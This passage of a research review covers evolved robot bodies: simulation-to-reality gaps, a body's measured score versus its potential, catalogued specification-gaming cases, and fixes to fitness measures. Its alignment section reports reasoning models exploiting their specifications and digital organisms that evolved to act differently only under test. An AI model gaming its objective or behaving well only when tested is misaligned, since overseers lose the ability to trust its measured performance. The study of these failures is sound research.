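where v is the forward speed in metres per second. It equals 1 at the target of 0.6 metres per second and falls to about 0.09 at twice that speed, the same as for standing still. Other terms penalised abrupt changes in the commands, rapid acceleration of the joints and joint speeds above 10 radians per second, which would have made twitching like that of Sims's swimmers expensive.

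Yu and colleagues built three of the designs that the search found. The robots ranked in the same order of speed on a real flat surface as in simulation, but with only three robots, the order would match by chance one time in six. The outdoor tests are stronger evidence that the designs work outside the simulator. The robots had learned on a simulated flat plane, yet they walked over grass, sand, mud, gravel and tree roots without further training.

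In a separate set of experiments, Strgar and colleagues limited robots to at most two motorised springs so that they could build one. The robot they chose moved 0.6 body lengths in five cycles of its springs in simulation and 0.8 in reality. When they replaced one of the motorised springs with a passive one, the robot stopped moving forward, which shows that the evolved arrangement of motors mattered. But they drove the springs by hand to imitate the simulated gait, so they tested the body more than its neural network. The test also provides little evidence about the main runs, where a robot could have hundreds of motorised springs.

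In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) narrowed the gap between simulation and reality by adjusting the physical test to match the simulator. Their program designed a soft robot by calculating how changes to its shape and muscles would affect its speed. They built the robot and coated both it and the floor in cornstarch to reproduce the simulated friction. It moved significantly further than a robot the program had not optimised. The result shows that the body works in conditions that resemble the simulation, but not how it would perform on an ordinary floor.

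Choosing simpler bodies does not reliably narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) built a selection of automatically designed flapping wings and found that the gap neither rose nor fell steadily as the designs became more complex (*Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*). They suggest that some details of a wing's shape narrow the gap more than others.

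The remaining option is to evolve physical robots directly. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) reports that this can work, and argues that no other approach could bypass the reality gap completely. Guo and colleagues consider it too expensive for all but the simplest robots. A laboratory can also differ from the place where the robot will work, and robots can adapt to the peculiarities of a laboratory as readily as to those of a simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip. It performed its task perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory where it evolved.

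## Does a body's score show how good the body is?

Errors in the simulated physics can give a robot a false score, but even a correct score can be misleading about the body, because it measures how well the body and its controller perform together. Suppose body A scores 5 and body B scores 3 with their current controllers, but after thorough training A would score 6 and B would score 9. A program that compares current scores keeps A and deletes B.

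A body's potential is the highest score it could reach with any controller, on the same task and under the same fitness function. In the notation of the two nested searches, the potential is R(π*(ω), ω), but the program measures R(π, ω), where π is the body's current controller. Apart from random variation between trials, this score cannot exceed the potential. The gap is usually largest for new bodies, whose controllers evolved to drive their parents' bodies. The current score is therefore a proxy for the potential, even if the fitness function describes the designer's aim perfectly.

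Robots with nearly the same score can also differ in ways the score doesn't show. *Beyond Task Reward* (2026) describes two voxel robots that scored 10.58 and 10.60 on a walking task, although one depended on its controller far more than the other.

### Protecting new bodies

In *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) use an imaginary four-legged robot to show how a good body can get a low score. The robot's controller swings each leg with just enough force to take a step. A mutation then makes the legs longer, which would allow a faster walk, but the old force no longer swings them far enough. The robot stumbles and selection removes it. If most changes to the body fail like this, the population settles on one kind of body before better kinds have been tested with a suitable controller, a problem researchers call premature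 convergence.

One remedy gives each robot an age, counted in generations since its body last changed. A robot can displace another only if it scores higher and is no older. Suppose A is 40 generations old and B is a newborn that scores less than 4. A cannot displace B, however high A scores, but another newborn that scores 4 can. If mutations to B's controller raise its score to 5.5 within ten generations, and A scores less than that, B displaces A.

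In 30 runs with each method, the best soft robots travelled 31.95 voxels on average with protection and 21.72 without it. Varying the share of mutations that altered the body instead of the controller from 1 to 99 per cent had not solved the problem. Protection also keeps the population more varied, which the researchers acknowledge could explain some of the gain.

A protected robot can have offspring while its controller is still poor, so an unproven body can spread. Luo and colleagues avoid this by having each new robot finish learning before it can reproduce or be removed.

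### Were there better bodies to find?

The 2017 experiment shows that protection helps, but it doesn't show that the unprotected runs had missed particular bodies. Mertan and Cheney looked for such bodies in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024). They evolved flat voxel robots in 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 grids, on level ground and on an uneven, moving bridge, with ten runs for each of the four combinations of grid and terrain. In one version, a neural network drove the muscles and evolved along with the body. In the other, all the muscles expanded and contracted in a fixed rhythm, so only the body could improve.

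The fixed rhythm produced better robots in every setting. Mertan and Cheney then took the bodies from those runs and evolved a neural network for each one from scratch. In three of the four settings, these robots beat those whose bodies and networks had evolved together. Co-optimisation had therefore missed bodies that work better with a neural network. Evolving new networks for the co-optimised bodies made no significant difference, which suggests that the bodies were limiting those robots' performance.

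The shapes differed too. On level ground in the smaller grid, the fixed-rhythm runs kept producing a muscular base with an upright piece at each end, like a head and a tail, while co-optimisation produced a different body in almost every run. Mertan and Cheney interpret this variety as a sign that each search had stopped somewhere different.

### A map of every small body

One needs to know the potential of every body to see which ones a search throws away. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, estimated it for every usable body in a 3 × 3 grid. Each cell could be empty, soft, rigid, or one of two kinds of muscle, and a body needed at least three muscle voxels, which left 1,305,840 bodies. They evolved a population of 20 neural networks for 300 generations for each body and recorded the best score.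 A robot that never moved scored −5, one that reached the end of the course just in time scored about 1, and faster robots scored more.

They then ran three co-optimisation methods 100 times each, for 10,000 generations. Half the mutations changed one voxel and the other half changed the network. They called a body near-optimal if its potential lay in the top 30 per cent of the range of scores, and 308 bodies met this threshold.

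| Method | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended on a body one voxel away from a better one |
|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness: a robot has to beat rivals that have had no more time to improve | 17 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites: keeps the best robot for each combination of muscle and passive voxel counts | 22 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Protection of new bodies | 13 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

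When Mertan and Cheney used the mapped potential as the score and evolved only the body, the search consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations, so the bodies themselves were not hard to search. No designer could do this in practice, because it requires the finished map.

The researchers also used the map to compare each selection with the one the bodies' potentials would have produced. Throughout the runs, all three methods eliminated bodies with higher potential than those they kept at high rates. On average, changing a voxel lowered a body's measured score more than its potential, so the program consistently undervalued new bodies.

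Mertan and Cheney explain this as a first-mover advantage. Among the best bodies, scores early in training barely predicted the final order, so the first choices between them were close to random. The bodies that happened to survive then accumulated improvements to their controllers. A better body that appeared later had to compete against them using a controller that did not suit it. They compare this to customers who stay with an old product because switching is costly.

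This explanation is probably incomplete. The age-fitness method undervalued new bodies the least and was best at choosing those with high potential. Yet it most often ended with a body that was one voxel change away from a better one, while MAP-Elites, which undervalued new bodies the most, did so least often.

The poor result for protection is also surprising after its success in 2017, although one of its runs found the best robot of all. Mertan and Cheney suggest that the two versions used different rules for deciding which offspring to protect. The robots' controllers also differed. The 2017 controllers set only the timing of each muscle and one overall frequency, whereas the newer ones were neural networks with 1,417 adjustable numbers, which may take longer to adapt to a new body.

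The map's scores are too low for some bodies. Its highest score was 2.35 until the co-optimisation runs found better controllers for 94,201 bodies and raised the maximum to 5.87. None of the 308 near-optimal bodies would have reached the 2.53 threshold on the original map. Bodies that the runs tested little or not at all may be just as good, so the searches may have missed more good bodies than the table shows.

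Training one body for longer may not fully reveal its potential either. Mertan and Cheney took the five best bodies and evolved networks for each from scratch, in ten runs of 10,000 generations. For two of the bodies, they estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that a network evolved this way would perform as well as the one from co-optimisation, which had evolved in a series of other bodies first. They caution that they had picked these cases from 300 co-optimisation runs, each with twice the computing budget.

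### Can a fixed gait stand in for training?

Training a controller for every body takes a lot of computation, so some researchers drive all the bodies with the same simple gait and measure how far each one travels. Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026) did this in *PĀŅINI* with simulated robots that had two to eight legs and joints that followed a fixed wave. They also checked whether this distance predicted how well a body would do when a trained neural network controlled it.

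In a first set of 28 bodies, they found no relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.007. They then corrected an error in how the program attached limbs and tested a new set of 31 bodies. The correlation was 0.355, with a p-value of 0.050, which means a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the two measures were unrelated.

Both samples are too small to measure the correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.38, and the second with one from about 0 to 0.63. These ranges overlap so much that the correction to the limbs may have made no difference to the relationship. Measuring a correlation of this size to within 0.1 either way would take about 300 bodies. Debnath and Roy Choudhury report that they could not re-check the second result because they never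 transferred the data on individual bodies from the computing cluster. The two samples make it unlikely that the fixed gait is a close substitute for training, since a correlation of 0.8 lies well outside both ranges.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained controllers for 672 final designs from 28 search methods. The methods' average ranks under the fixed gait correlated weakly with their ranks after training (0.17, not significant). One method produced the same body in all 24 of its runs. Its average rank was about 20th under the fixed gait but about 5th after training, which was the best average of any method after training. That body resembles B in the example, but one body cannot show how common such cases are.

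A body's score under a fixed rhythm is a poor measure of its potential only if the robot will later have a different controller. In Cheney's 2013 soft robots, the rhythm was the only controller, so a body's score in the trial measured its potential.

### How much training is enough?

If neither the inherited controller nor a fixed gait is reliable, the designer has to decide how long to train each body. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* separates a body's potential from the speed at which its controller learns. Leaving out random variation, it models the score after n rounds of training as

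score = P × tanh(s × n / 3,000),

where P is the potential and s the learning speed. The tanh function rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Bodies A and B fit the formula if A has a potential of 6 and a learning speed of 12, and B has a potential of 9 and a learning speed of 3.5.

| Rounds of training | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | **5.0** | 3.0 |
| 600 | **5.9** | 5.4 |
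| 1,000 | 6.0 | **7.4** |
| 3,000 | 6.0 | **9.0** |

A program that stops before about 680 rounds selects A, and one that trains for longer selects B.

The study evolved 5 × 5 voxel robots to carry a box, push a box or cross a soft bridge. Researchers commonly train such robots for 1,000 rounds, but the scores took an average of about 2,200 rounds to level off in the two box tasks and 1,730 on the bridge. Among the top 5 per cent of box carriers (250 bodies), the correlation between learning speed and potential was only 0.05. However, a sample with such a narrow range of potential can hide a relationship that exists among bodies in general.

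Shorter training selected for faster learners. With only 200 rounds of training, the survivors' learning speed rose over generations, while with 3,000 it stayed fairly steady. Earlier work reported such a rise and took it as evidence that evolution naturally favours bodies that learn quickly. The new study attributes the rise to stopping training too soon.

Box carriers with a moderate number of empty cells learned faster than very full or very sparse ones. Short training would therefore favour moderately open bodies, even if the fitness function did not reward openness.

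The study's method, AdaControl, adjusts the amount of training in each generation. It trains every robot for 500 rounds, makes a provisional selection and estimates how fast each robot learns. If the selected robots learn more than 10 per cent faster on average than the whole population, it trains all of them for another 100 rounds and selects again. It stops when the difference falls below 10 per cent or the training reaches 2,000 rounds.

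AdaControl found robots about as good as those from runs with 3,000 rounds of training per body, while using 65 to 81 per cent less training. Compared with the usual 1,000 rounds, it saved about 40 per cent of the training on two tasks and none on the third. It also found a wider variety of good bodies than full training did on both box tasks. This gain in variety may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the 10 per cent limit by comparing how much variety different limits produced on the same three tasks. Each result comes from five runs.

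### The rules of training matter too

Even thorough training does not give a body one definite score. In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) trained controllers for 100 jointed robots under three rules for when a fall ends a training attempt. The strict rule ended the attempt when the robot's torso dropped below half its starting height, the standard rule ended it below a fifth, and the third rule never ended it because of a fall. The reward at each step and the final test were the same under all three rules.

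The rankings from the strict version and the version without resets had a correlation of 0.21. The researchers would have expected about 0.89 if the two had differed only in the random starting conditions of training. Their top-20 lists shared ten bodies, while two runs of the same version would have shared about 16.

Some of the disagreement came from 11 bodies that fell below the strict limit almost as soon as an attempt began, but the correlation was still only 0.25 without them. Every controller trained for five million steps, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

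When falls no longer ended an attempt, bodies evolved on flat ground lost 45 per cent of their standard reward on average, while those evolved on rough ground lost 16 per cent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the flat-ground bodies, which evolved for speed, had rarely had to cope with the positions that follow a fall. A designer who compares scores under only one rule for falls could easily mistake an effect of that rule for a quality of the body.

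### What a proof of optimality guarantees

AdaControl improves the scores that selection uses. *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (Song, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents MISCO, a system that instead changes how the program proposes new bodies. It replaces random mutation with a neural network that learns which arrangements of voxels tend to score well and generates similar ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a controller for each proposed body.

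MISCO provably finds at least one optimal body with probability 1 as the number of generations grows without limit. The proof requires the network to change more and more slowly, so that no body's chance of being proposed falls too fast. This is a weak guarantee, because choosing bodies entirely at random would also find an optimal one eventually. The experiments tested 1,000 bodies per task, out of about 300 quadrillion ways to fill a 5 × 5 grid with the five options for each cell.

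According to a second theorem, the gap to the best score shrinks by a roughly constant proportion per generation over the long run. The theorem applies only if the chance of closing a given fraction of the gap within a fixed number of generations never falls below some positive value. This excludes searches in which improvements keep getting harder to find near the best body, which is where one would expect difficulty.

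Both theorems take the measured score as given. If training stops while A scores 5 and B scores 3, A counts as the better design and both proofs still hold. A body can therefore be provably optimal in this sense and still have less potential than one the program rejected.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the version of MISCO that concentrates on high scorers found the best robot in five of eight tasks, averaged over three runs. Its advantage was largest in harder tasks such as climbing. This is evidence that it searches efficiently for high measured scores, which is useful if training is long enough for those scores to reflect a body's potential. The AdaControl study, by several of the same researchers, found that a simple evolutionary algorithm with better-timed training could rival two earlier systems that used generative networks.

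### Which odd bodies could come from weak search?

Weak search can explain why an odd body won only if another body would have scored higher on the same fitness function. Leftover parts, such as a stray voxel or the stump of a leg, are good candidates for this explanation. If removing the part would raise the robot's score after retraining, the search missed a higher-scoring body. Many runs on the 3 × 3 map ended one voxel away from such a body.

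Bodies that are unusually easy to control are also candidates. Examples include the joint-only robots that evolved without learning in Luo's 2022 experiment, and perhaps the two-jointed snakes of Li and colleagues.

Falling towers score well because the fitness function counts a fall as travel. Weak search can then keep them in the population after better walkers have become possible, because a tower's first score is already close to its potential, while a new walker's may be far below its own.

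Krcah's pole creatures scored far higher than the jumpers he wanted, so weak search does not explain them. A stronger search might have found even better ways to lift the foot of a pole. The blocky soft robots of 2013 moved to a fixed rhythm, so undertrained controllers cannot explain their shapes either. The likelier causes are the lack of a penalty for using material and the CPPN's bias towards solid shapes.

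Repeating the run only partly separates these explanations. If every run ends with a different odd body, the searches probably stopped in different places. If the same odd body keeps appearing, the fitness function may favour it, but so may short training, which gives fast learners the same advantage in every run. As with the snakes, a more direct test is to train the odd body and its rejected rivals thoroughly and then compare them, preferably under more than one reset rule. If a rejected rival scores higher, the odd body was selected because of a flaw in the search.

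## Which cases are on record, and which of them are specification gaming?

Most of the clearest cases in the earlier sections, including the falling towers and twitching swimmers, appear in two collections. The collections overlap considerably, and both include cases that are arguably not specification gaming.

### The two collections

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to the mailing lists of researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms. They received 90 submissions and published a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the people who ran the experiments vouch for the stories.

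They sorted the stories into four categories:

- misspecified fitness functions, where the experimenter asked for something other than what they meant
- unintended debugging, where evolution exploited a fault in the software or hardware
- exceeded expectations, where the solution was legitimate but nobody had thought of it or believed it possible
- convergence with biology, where the result resembled something in nature.

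More than half of the stories that have their own heading in the article are in the last two categories. The article collects surprising results, and only some of them involve specification gaming.

Victoria Krakovna's list is meant to contain only specification gaming. It began in April 2018 as a spreadsheet of 30 cases merged from several older lists. Anyone can propose an addition through a public form. The list covers learning systems of every kind, including programs that play video games. Krakovna and colleagues said it had around 60 cases in 2020, and the copy in *Specification Gaming Examples*, stored in April 2024, has 62. The newest dated source in that copy is from 2021, and the newest on evolved creatures is from 2019.

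Krakovna decides whether each submission fits the definition and often shortens the summary. When the list had about 50 entries, she estimated that she had spent around ten hours on it, which is enough time to read and sort submissions but not to investigate them. Most rows link to an original source, but the sources range from journal papers to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum's owner rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors, and the robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

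Fourteen of the 62 entries cite Lehman and colleagues, including five of the seven labelled "Evolved creatures". The falling towers, for example, are a single case that appears in both the list and that paper.

The collections also classify some cases differently. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how the arm would move a box without grasping it. The search found a way of hitting the box that forced the gripper open. Krakovna lists this as gaming, while Lehman and colleagues put it under unintended debugging.

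In another experiment, researchers looked for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as exceeding expectations, and it does not appear in the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list. Like the gripper, the robot got round a restriction that the researchers had thought would hold, but its gait was what they had asked for, whereas the gripper's success undermined the experiment.

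### What the stories cannot show

Neither collection can show how often gaming happens, because nobody knows how many experiments the stories came from. Ninety submissions could come from a few hundred runs or from a million. Lehman and colleagues suspect that the most common kind of surprise in their field is a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. They leave it to future work to survey how often researchers are surprised.

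Collections of stories probably contain too many amusing cases, because people retell them. Journal articles contain too few, because researchers usually fix the fault, rerun the experiment and report only the final version.

A case also gets recorded only if somebody notices the problem. Krcah did not discover that his pole creatures weren't jumping until he watched them. If a loophole had added 5 per cent to the score of a robot that otherwise walked normally, probably nobody would have looked, and the case would be in neither collection.

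To estimate how often specification gaming occurs, a researcher would need to choose a set of runs in advance and inspect the winner of each, whether or not its score looked suspicious. If ten of 100 winners were gaming the specification, the true rate would probably be between about 5 and 18 per cent. That estimate would apply only to the task, encoding and simulator used. Strgar and colleagues' automatic check gives a rate of sorts, but it caught unstable physics and missed the leaning towers.

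One well-documented case is enough to show that a particular measure can be gamed, so for that purpose the quality of the account matters more than the number of cases.

### Free births in PolyWorld

One of the oldest entries on Krakovna's list comes from a simulation in which the creatures had no set task. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat world where food grows at random places and simple organisms move about. Each organism has a neural network that receives a strip of coloured pixels as its view of the world. It can eat, mate, fight, move, turn, change the width of its view and brighten its front. All of these actions use energy, as does the neural network's activity, and the organism can replace that energy only by eating.

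A dead organism turns into food, so organisms can live by killing each other. Each organism has two energy stores, and an attack drains only the one that keeps it alive. The other determines how much food the carcass contains, so an organism killed in a fight can still be a large meal.

Early in a run, the program could keep the world populated by breeding organisms that scored well on a provisional fitness function, which rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy left. Once the organisms reproduced fast enough to replace those that died, selection depended only on survival and reproduction. Yaeger hoped that complex survival strategies would emerge without anyone programming them.

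In several runs he instead got what he calls "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought them, killed them and ate the dead. They were most common in the early simulations, where parents did not have to give any of their own energy to a child.

Suppose two parents have 100 units of energy each and their child starts life with 50. If the parents give up no energy, the birth adds 50 units to the world, and a parent that eats the child gains energy. Yaeger changed the rule so that each parent gave the child part of its own energy, in a proportion set by a gene. If each parent gives 25 units, the total stays at 200. Under the new rule, cannibalism occurred only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where organisms that moved poorly tended to collect.

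According to the entry on Krakovna's list, the cannibals mated mostly to produce children they could eat, or use as mates to produce more edible children. Yaeger had tested how important this food supply was by removing the food that dead organisms normally leave behind. Cannibal-like colonies still emerged, and he concluded that the main benefit of staying put was a ready supply of mates.

Taking energy from the parents at each birth reduced the behaviour, but removing the carcasses did not prevent it. This may be because a newborn's starting energy, when it was not taken from the parents, mattered more than the newborn's value as food. If that energy lasted until the newborn had mated with its neighbours, a family could continue for generations while eating very little. This is only a guess, because Yaeger does not state which birth rule applied when he removed the carcasses.

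PolyWorld does not fit the definition of specification gaming neatly. The cannibals survived and reproduced, which was all that selection required, and they had no task to fail. The fault lay in the rules of the simulated world, which created energy from nothing, as Sims's first simulator did. The case is therefore closer to a simulator exploit than to a badly chosen score, although one could also describe it as an omitted penalty.

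Another of Yaeger's populations, the "frenetic joggers", lived in a world without edges or barriers. They ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate, and met enough food and partners to keep going. Yaeger found this solution adequate but not very interesting. The joggers fell as far short of his hopes as the cannibals did, but their behavior did not depend on an error, and the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list does not include them.

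Genes in PolyWorld set an organism's size, strength and top speed. The loophole changed how the cannibals lived, but Yaeger reports no evidence that it changed their bodies.

### The Minitaur and its ball

In *Evolving Stable Strategies* (Ha, 2017), the body could not change. Ha evolved neural networks to control a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot that also exists as a physical machine. Another programmer, Erwin Coumans, had tried putting a duck on the simulated robot's back and counting the trial as a failure if the duck fell off. Learning to carry something was meant to make the robot walk more steadily, so that its controller would work better on the real machine.

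The duck had a flat bottom and was fairly easy to carry. Even a controller trained without the duck could carry it to some extent. Ha therefore replaced it with a ball, expecting the robot to learn to balance it. Instead, the robot let the ball slide into a hole in its body made for the legs and carried it across the floor there. Ha concluded that a search will exploit any design flaw in its environment.

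The program checked whether the ball had fallen, but Ha wanted the robot to balance it. The simulated physics probably didn't cause the problem, because a real ball could also lodge in a real hole. If Ha had wanted a robot to deliver balls, the hole would have been a good solution.

Ha then made the ball smaller, and the search found a controller that balanced it while walking and could also carry the duck. He doesn't explain why the smaller ball could not rest in the hole, though it may have fallen through. The new controller also had randomness built into its network, and Ha doesn't say whether the first one did, so the smaller ball may not have been the only reason for the improvement. He gives no scores for either controller.

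### Cases involving bodies and creatures

The table lists these two cases, those from earlier sections, and one new case from Krakovna's list. The new case is a game about evolution in which creatures could gain energy by suffocating themselves, until the programmer had to remove the exploit. The "gap" column sorts the cases by the three ways a robot can score high without being good: the measure rewards the wrong event, the measure omits a cost, or the simulator makes an error.

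| Case | Wanted | Measured | What evolved | Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's towers, 1994 | Movement using limbs, or like a snake's | Average horizontal speed | Tall bodies that fell over | Wrong event | One sentence in 1994; first-hand account in Lehman and colleagues |
| Sims's swimmers, 1994 | Swimming | Speed | Rapidly twitching small parts | Simulator error | First-hand account in Lehman and colleagues |
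| Sims's jumpers, 1994 | Jumping | Height of lowest part | Bodies that struck their own corners together | Simulator error | First-hand account in Lehman and colleagues |
| PolyWorld's cannibals, 1994 | Complex survival strategies | Survival and reproduction | Colonies that stayed in one place | Simulator error or omitted cost | Yaeger's own paper, with a follow-up test |
| Krcah's jumpers, 2008 | Jumping | Highest centre of gravity, then height of the block that started lowest | Motionless towers, then poles that turned over | Wrong event | First-hand account with some scores |
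| Cheney's vibrating robots | Fast soft robots | Distance | Bodies of a few voxels | Simulator error | First-hand account in Lehman and colleagues |
| Cheney's blocky robots, 2013 | Fast, varied soft robots | Distance | Bodies with more voxels than under a voxel cost | Omitted cost, if the designer wanted a light body | Experiment with 35 runs per treatment |
| Ceiling creature, 2015 | Clinging to the ceiling | Average height | A creature that left the simulated space | Simulator error and wrong event | Video |
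| Minitaur's ball, 2017 | Balancing a ball while walking | Walking without dropping the ball | A gait that kept the ball in a leg hole | Wrong event | Ha's own article, no scores |
| Ha's long-legged walker, 2018 | Walking to an exit | Reward for reaching the exit | Very long legs and a single fall | Wrong event | Ha's own paper |
| Suffocating creatures, 2018 | A game simulating evolution | Survival | Creatures that gained energy by suffocating | Simulator error | A phrase in the programmer's blog |
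| Modular snakes, 2018 onwards | Speed, and in one study legs | Speed or distance | Long chains of parts | None shown | Several controlled experiments |
| Box2D walkers, 2019 | Walking | Not stated | Legs that overlapped and slid | Simulator error | Video |
| Strgar's leaning towers, 2024 | Travel over the ground | Greatest distance | Thin bodies that tipped over | Wrong event | Paper reporting seven runs on flat ground |

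The blocky robots and the snakes have some of the best experimental evidence, but they are also the hardest to classify as specification gaming. Most of the clear cases of it come from short accounts with few or no numbers.

Omitted costs are rare in the table, perhaps because people are less likely to record a case that isn't surprising or funny, such as a heavy robot that walks well. The closest parallel in either collection is an evolved lens system described by Lehman and colleagues. It met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as two earlier families of solutions, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

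### A test for gaming

A body can reasonably be said to game its fitness function if it meets three conditions:

1. Somebody stated the intended goal before seeing the body.
2. The body fails to achieve that goal.
3. The body's score falls when the loophole is closed.

The first condition guards against hindsight, because a researcher who has watched a robot fall over can easily believe that the aim had always excluded falling. The second keeps inventive solutions such as the elbow gait from being classed as specification gaming, and the third requires that the high score came from the loophole.

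The best way to test the third condition is to score the same body again under the corrected rule, because a new evolutionary run might produce a different body by chance. The researcher should also rescore an ordinary body that does the task properly. If both scores fall by the same proportion, the new rule may only have made the task harder.

**The tower** counts as specification gaming, though there is some doubt about the first condition. Sims's published definition of walking covered any movement on land, which could include a fall. The report that he hoped for limbs or snakelike motion dates from 2020, but he was already trying to prevent falling in 1994, so his aim was narrower than his definition even then. A tower fails at that aim because it moves once and stops.

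Sims did not publish scores from before and after his repair, but a tower that collapses during the settling period can no longer score by falling, while a walker that can stand keeps its score. Krcah's pole creature is a clearer case of specification gaming, because his goal was plainly jumping, and Sims's measure for jumps would give the creature no score for standing on its head.

**The box** is not specification gaming. Cheney and colleagues wanted fast and varied soft robots and did not ask for light ones, so a blocky robot that covers the distance achieves the stated goal. A penalty for voxels would lower its score, but it would also lower every other robot's score, by an amount that depends on the penalty the designer chose. Adding the penalty would change the goal, unlike letting a tower settle, which keeps the goal of walking.

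The bulk may not be a response to the score. Lehman and colleagues describe how evolved computer programs fill up with code that does nothing. Mutations to this code are harmless, so a program with plenty of it is more likely to have offspring that work as well as it does. De Bruin and colleagues suspected something similar in their growing robots.

The 20-metre lens shows a weakness in the first condition. Nobody had stated a maximum thickness, presumably because nobody imagined needing one, yet any lens designer would reject the result. A goal can reasonably count as stated if the project's purpose makes it obvious. A lens has to be something people can build and use, but a soft robot that exists only to show what evolution can do in simulation has no equally obvious weight limit.

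**The snake** does not qualify as specification gaming either, at least where the goal was speed on flat ground. It moves quickly for the whole trial, and nobody has found a trick that its speed depends on. Li and colleagues hoped for legs, but their original score did not require them. Dividing that score by the share of the body near the ground favored robots that held more of their body off the ground. These robots could then overtake a snake, although the snake's own score could not fall.

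The case would be less clear if a designer had asked in advance for a robot that could cross varied ground. Miras's flat-ground robots mostly fell down the slope, so they would fail that goal and lose their scores on hillier ground. They would seem to meet all three conditions, but they had earned their flat-ground scores by moving as intended, and most people would call this a failure to generalise. The three conditions work only if a loophole means a way to score without doing the task that the trial was meant to measure.

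The third condition also rules out some features that only look strange. One of Krcah's swimmers had a small fin on its back that seemed decorative. The fin began as a large block, added at random early in the creature's evolution, that later got in the way of swimming. Mutation in that system could never delete a part, so evolution shrank the block to the minimum size and moved it to where it did the least harm. Closing a loophole lowers a creature's score, but removing this fin would probably have raised it slightly.

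### What alignment researchers infer from the cases

In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna calls the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing over 70 examples along with similar behaviour in human systems. The number matters because any single loophole looks easy to foresee once someone has found it, but a list of 50 suggests that designers will keep missing them. Lehman and colleagues similarly advise researchers to look at their own fitness functions as an adversary would. The cases support this advice well, but they are much weaker evidence about how often a modern AI system will game its objective, because the collections don't give the total number of systems the cases were drawn from, and most of the systems in them were small.

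Evidence from recent AI models is more direct. Baker and colleagues (2025) and Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), among others, give examples of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering, exploiting their specifications. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning makes this substantially more common. A larger budget for that training increases the rate slightly, and countermeasures applied when the model is in use reduce but don't eliminate the exploits. These results come from comparing models on the same set of tasks, so they measure how often models exploit their specifications and how that rate changes, which can't be measured from the stories about evolved creatures.

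The older cases also reveal little about what a system is trying to do. A tower has no plan to deceive anyone, and Krakovna treats goal-directedness as a separate question, on which she finds the theoretical arguments inconclusive. The same caution applies to a case that looks much more like deception, in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested every mutant in an isolated environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to respond to the test's fixed inputs by not replicating, and so passed. When he randomised the inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, which let some of them through. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This shows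 that selection can produce something that behaves well only under test, without any intention to mislead. We would need evidence from trained models to know whether one would do the same by planning to.

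## How can the fitness measure be repaired, and what does each repair cost?

Ofria needed three attempts to stop his organisms from replicating faster, and Krcah's repaired measure for jumping rewarded poles that turned over. Each of these repairs addressed one loophole that somebody had to find first. More general methods change how the program combines several measurements, or which robots compete with each other. These methods also require the designer to know something before the run begins, but what they need to know can vary by method.

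### Choosing a weight

The simplest repair is to subtract a cost term. Take three invented robots that run on the same kind of battery.

| Robot | Distance | Battery used | Distance minus 0.1 m per percentage point | Distance minus 0.3 m per percentage point | Distance × share of battery left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 20 m | 80% | **12** | −4 | 4 |
| Walker | 10 m | 40% | 6 | −2 | **6** |
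| Crawler | 4 m | 10% | 3 | **1** | 3.6 |

Subtraction selects the runner at the low penalty and the crawler at the high one, and no penalty in between selects the walker. At about 0.23 metres per percentage point, the runner and the crawler both score 1.7, while the walker scores only 0.9. On a graph of distance against battery use, the walker lies below the straight line from the crawler to the runner, and no subtracted penalty, whatever its size, can select a body below such a line.

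Multiplication selects the walker here, but it also has a built-in weight, because the designer decided what counts as a full battery. If the battery held twice as much, the robots would use 40, 20 and 5 per cent of it and score 12, 8 and 3.8, so the runner would win.

A robot that does nothing scores zero under both formulas. With subtraction, it wins once the penalty exceeds 0.4 metres per percentage point, because every moving robot in the table then scores below zero. With multiplication, it always loses to a robot that moves forward and has some charge left.

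Pareto selection uses no formula. It favours the robots on the Pareto front, which are those that no other robot beats on both distance and energy use. All three robots in the table are on the front. A robot that covered 9 metres with half its battery would not be, because the walker goes further on less energy. The motionless robot is on the front because nothing uses less energy. This is how robots made only of bricks survived in the battery experiments of Rebolledo and colleagues.

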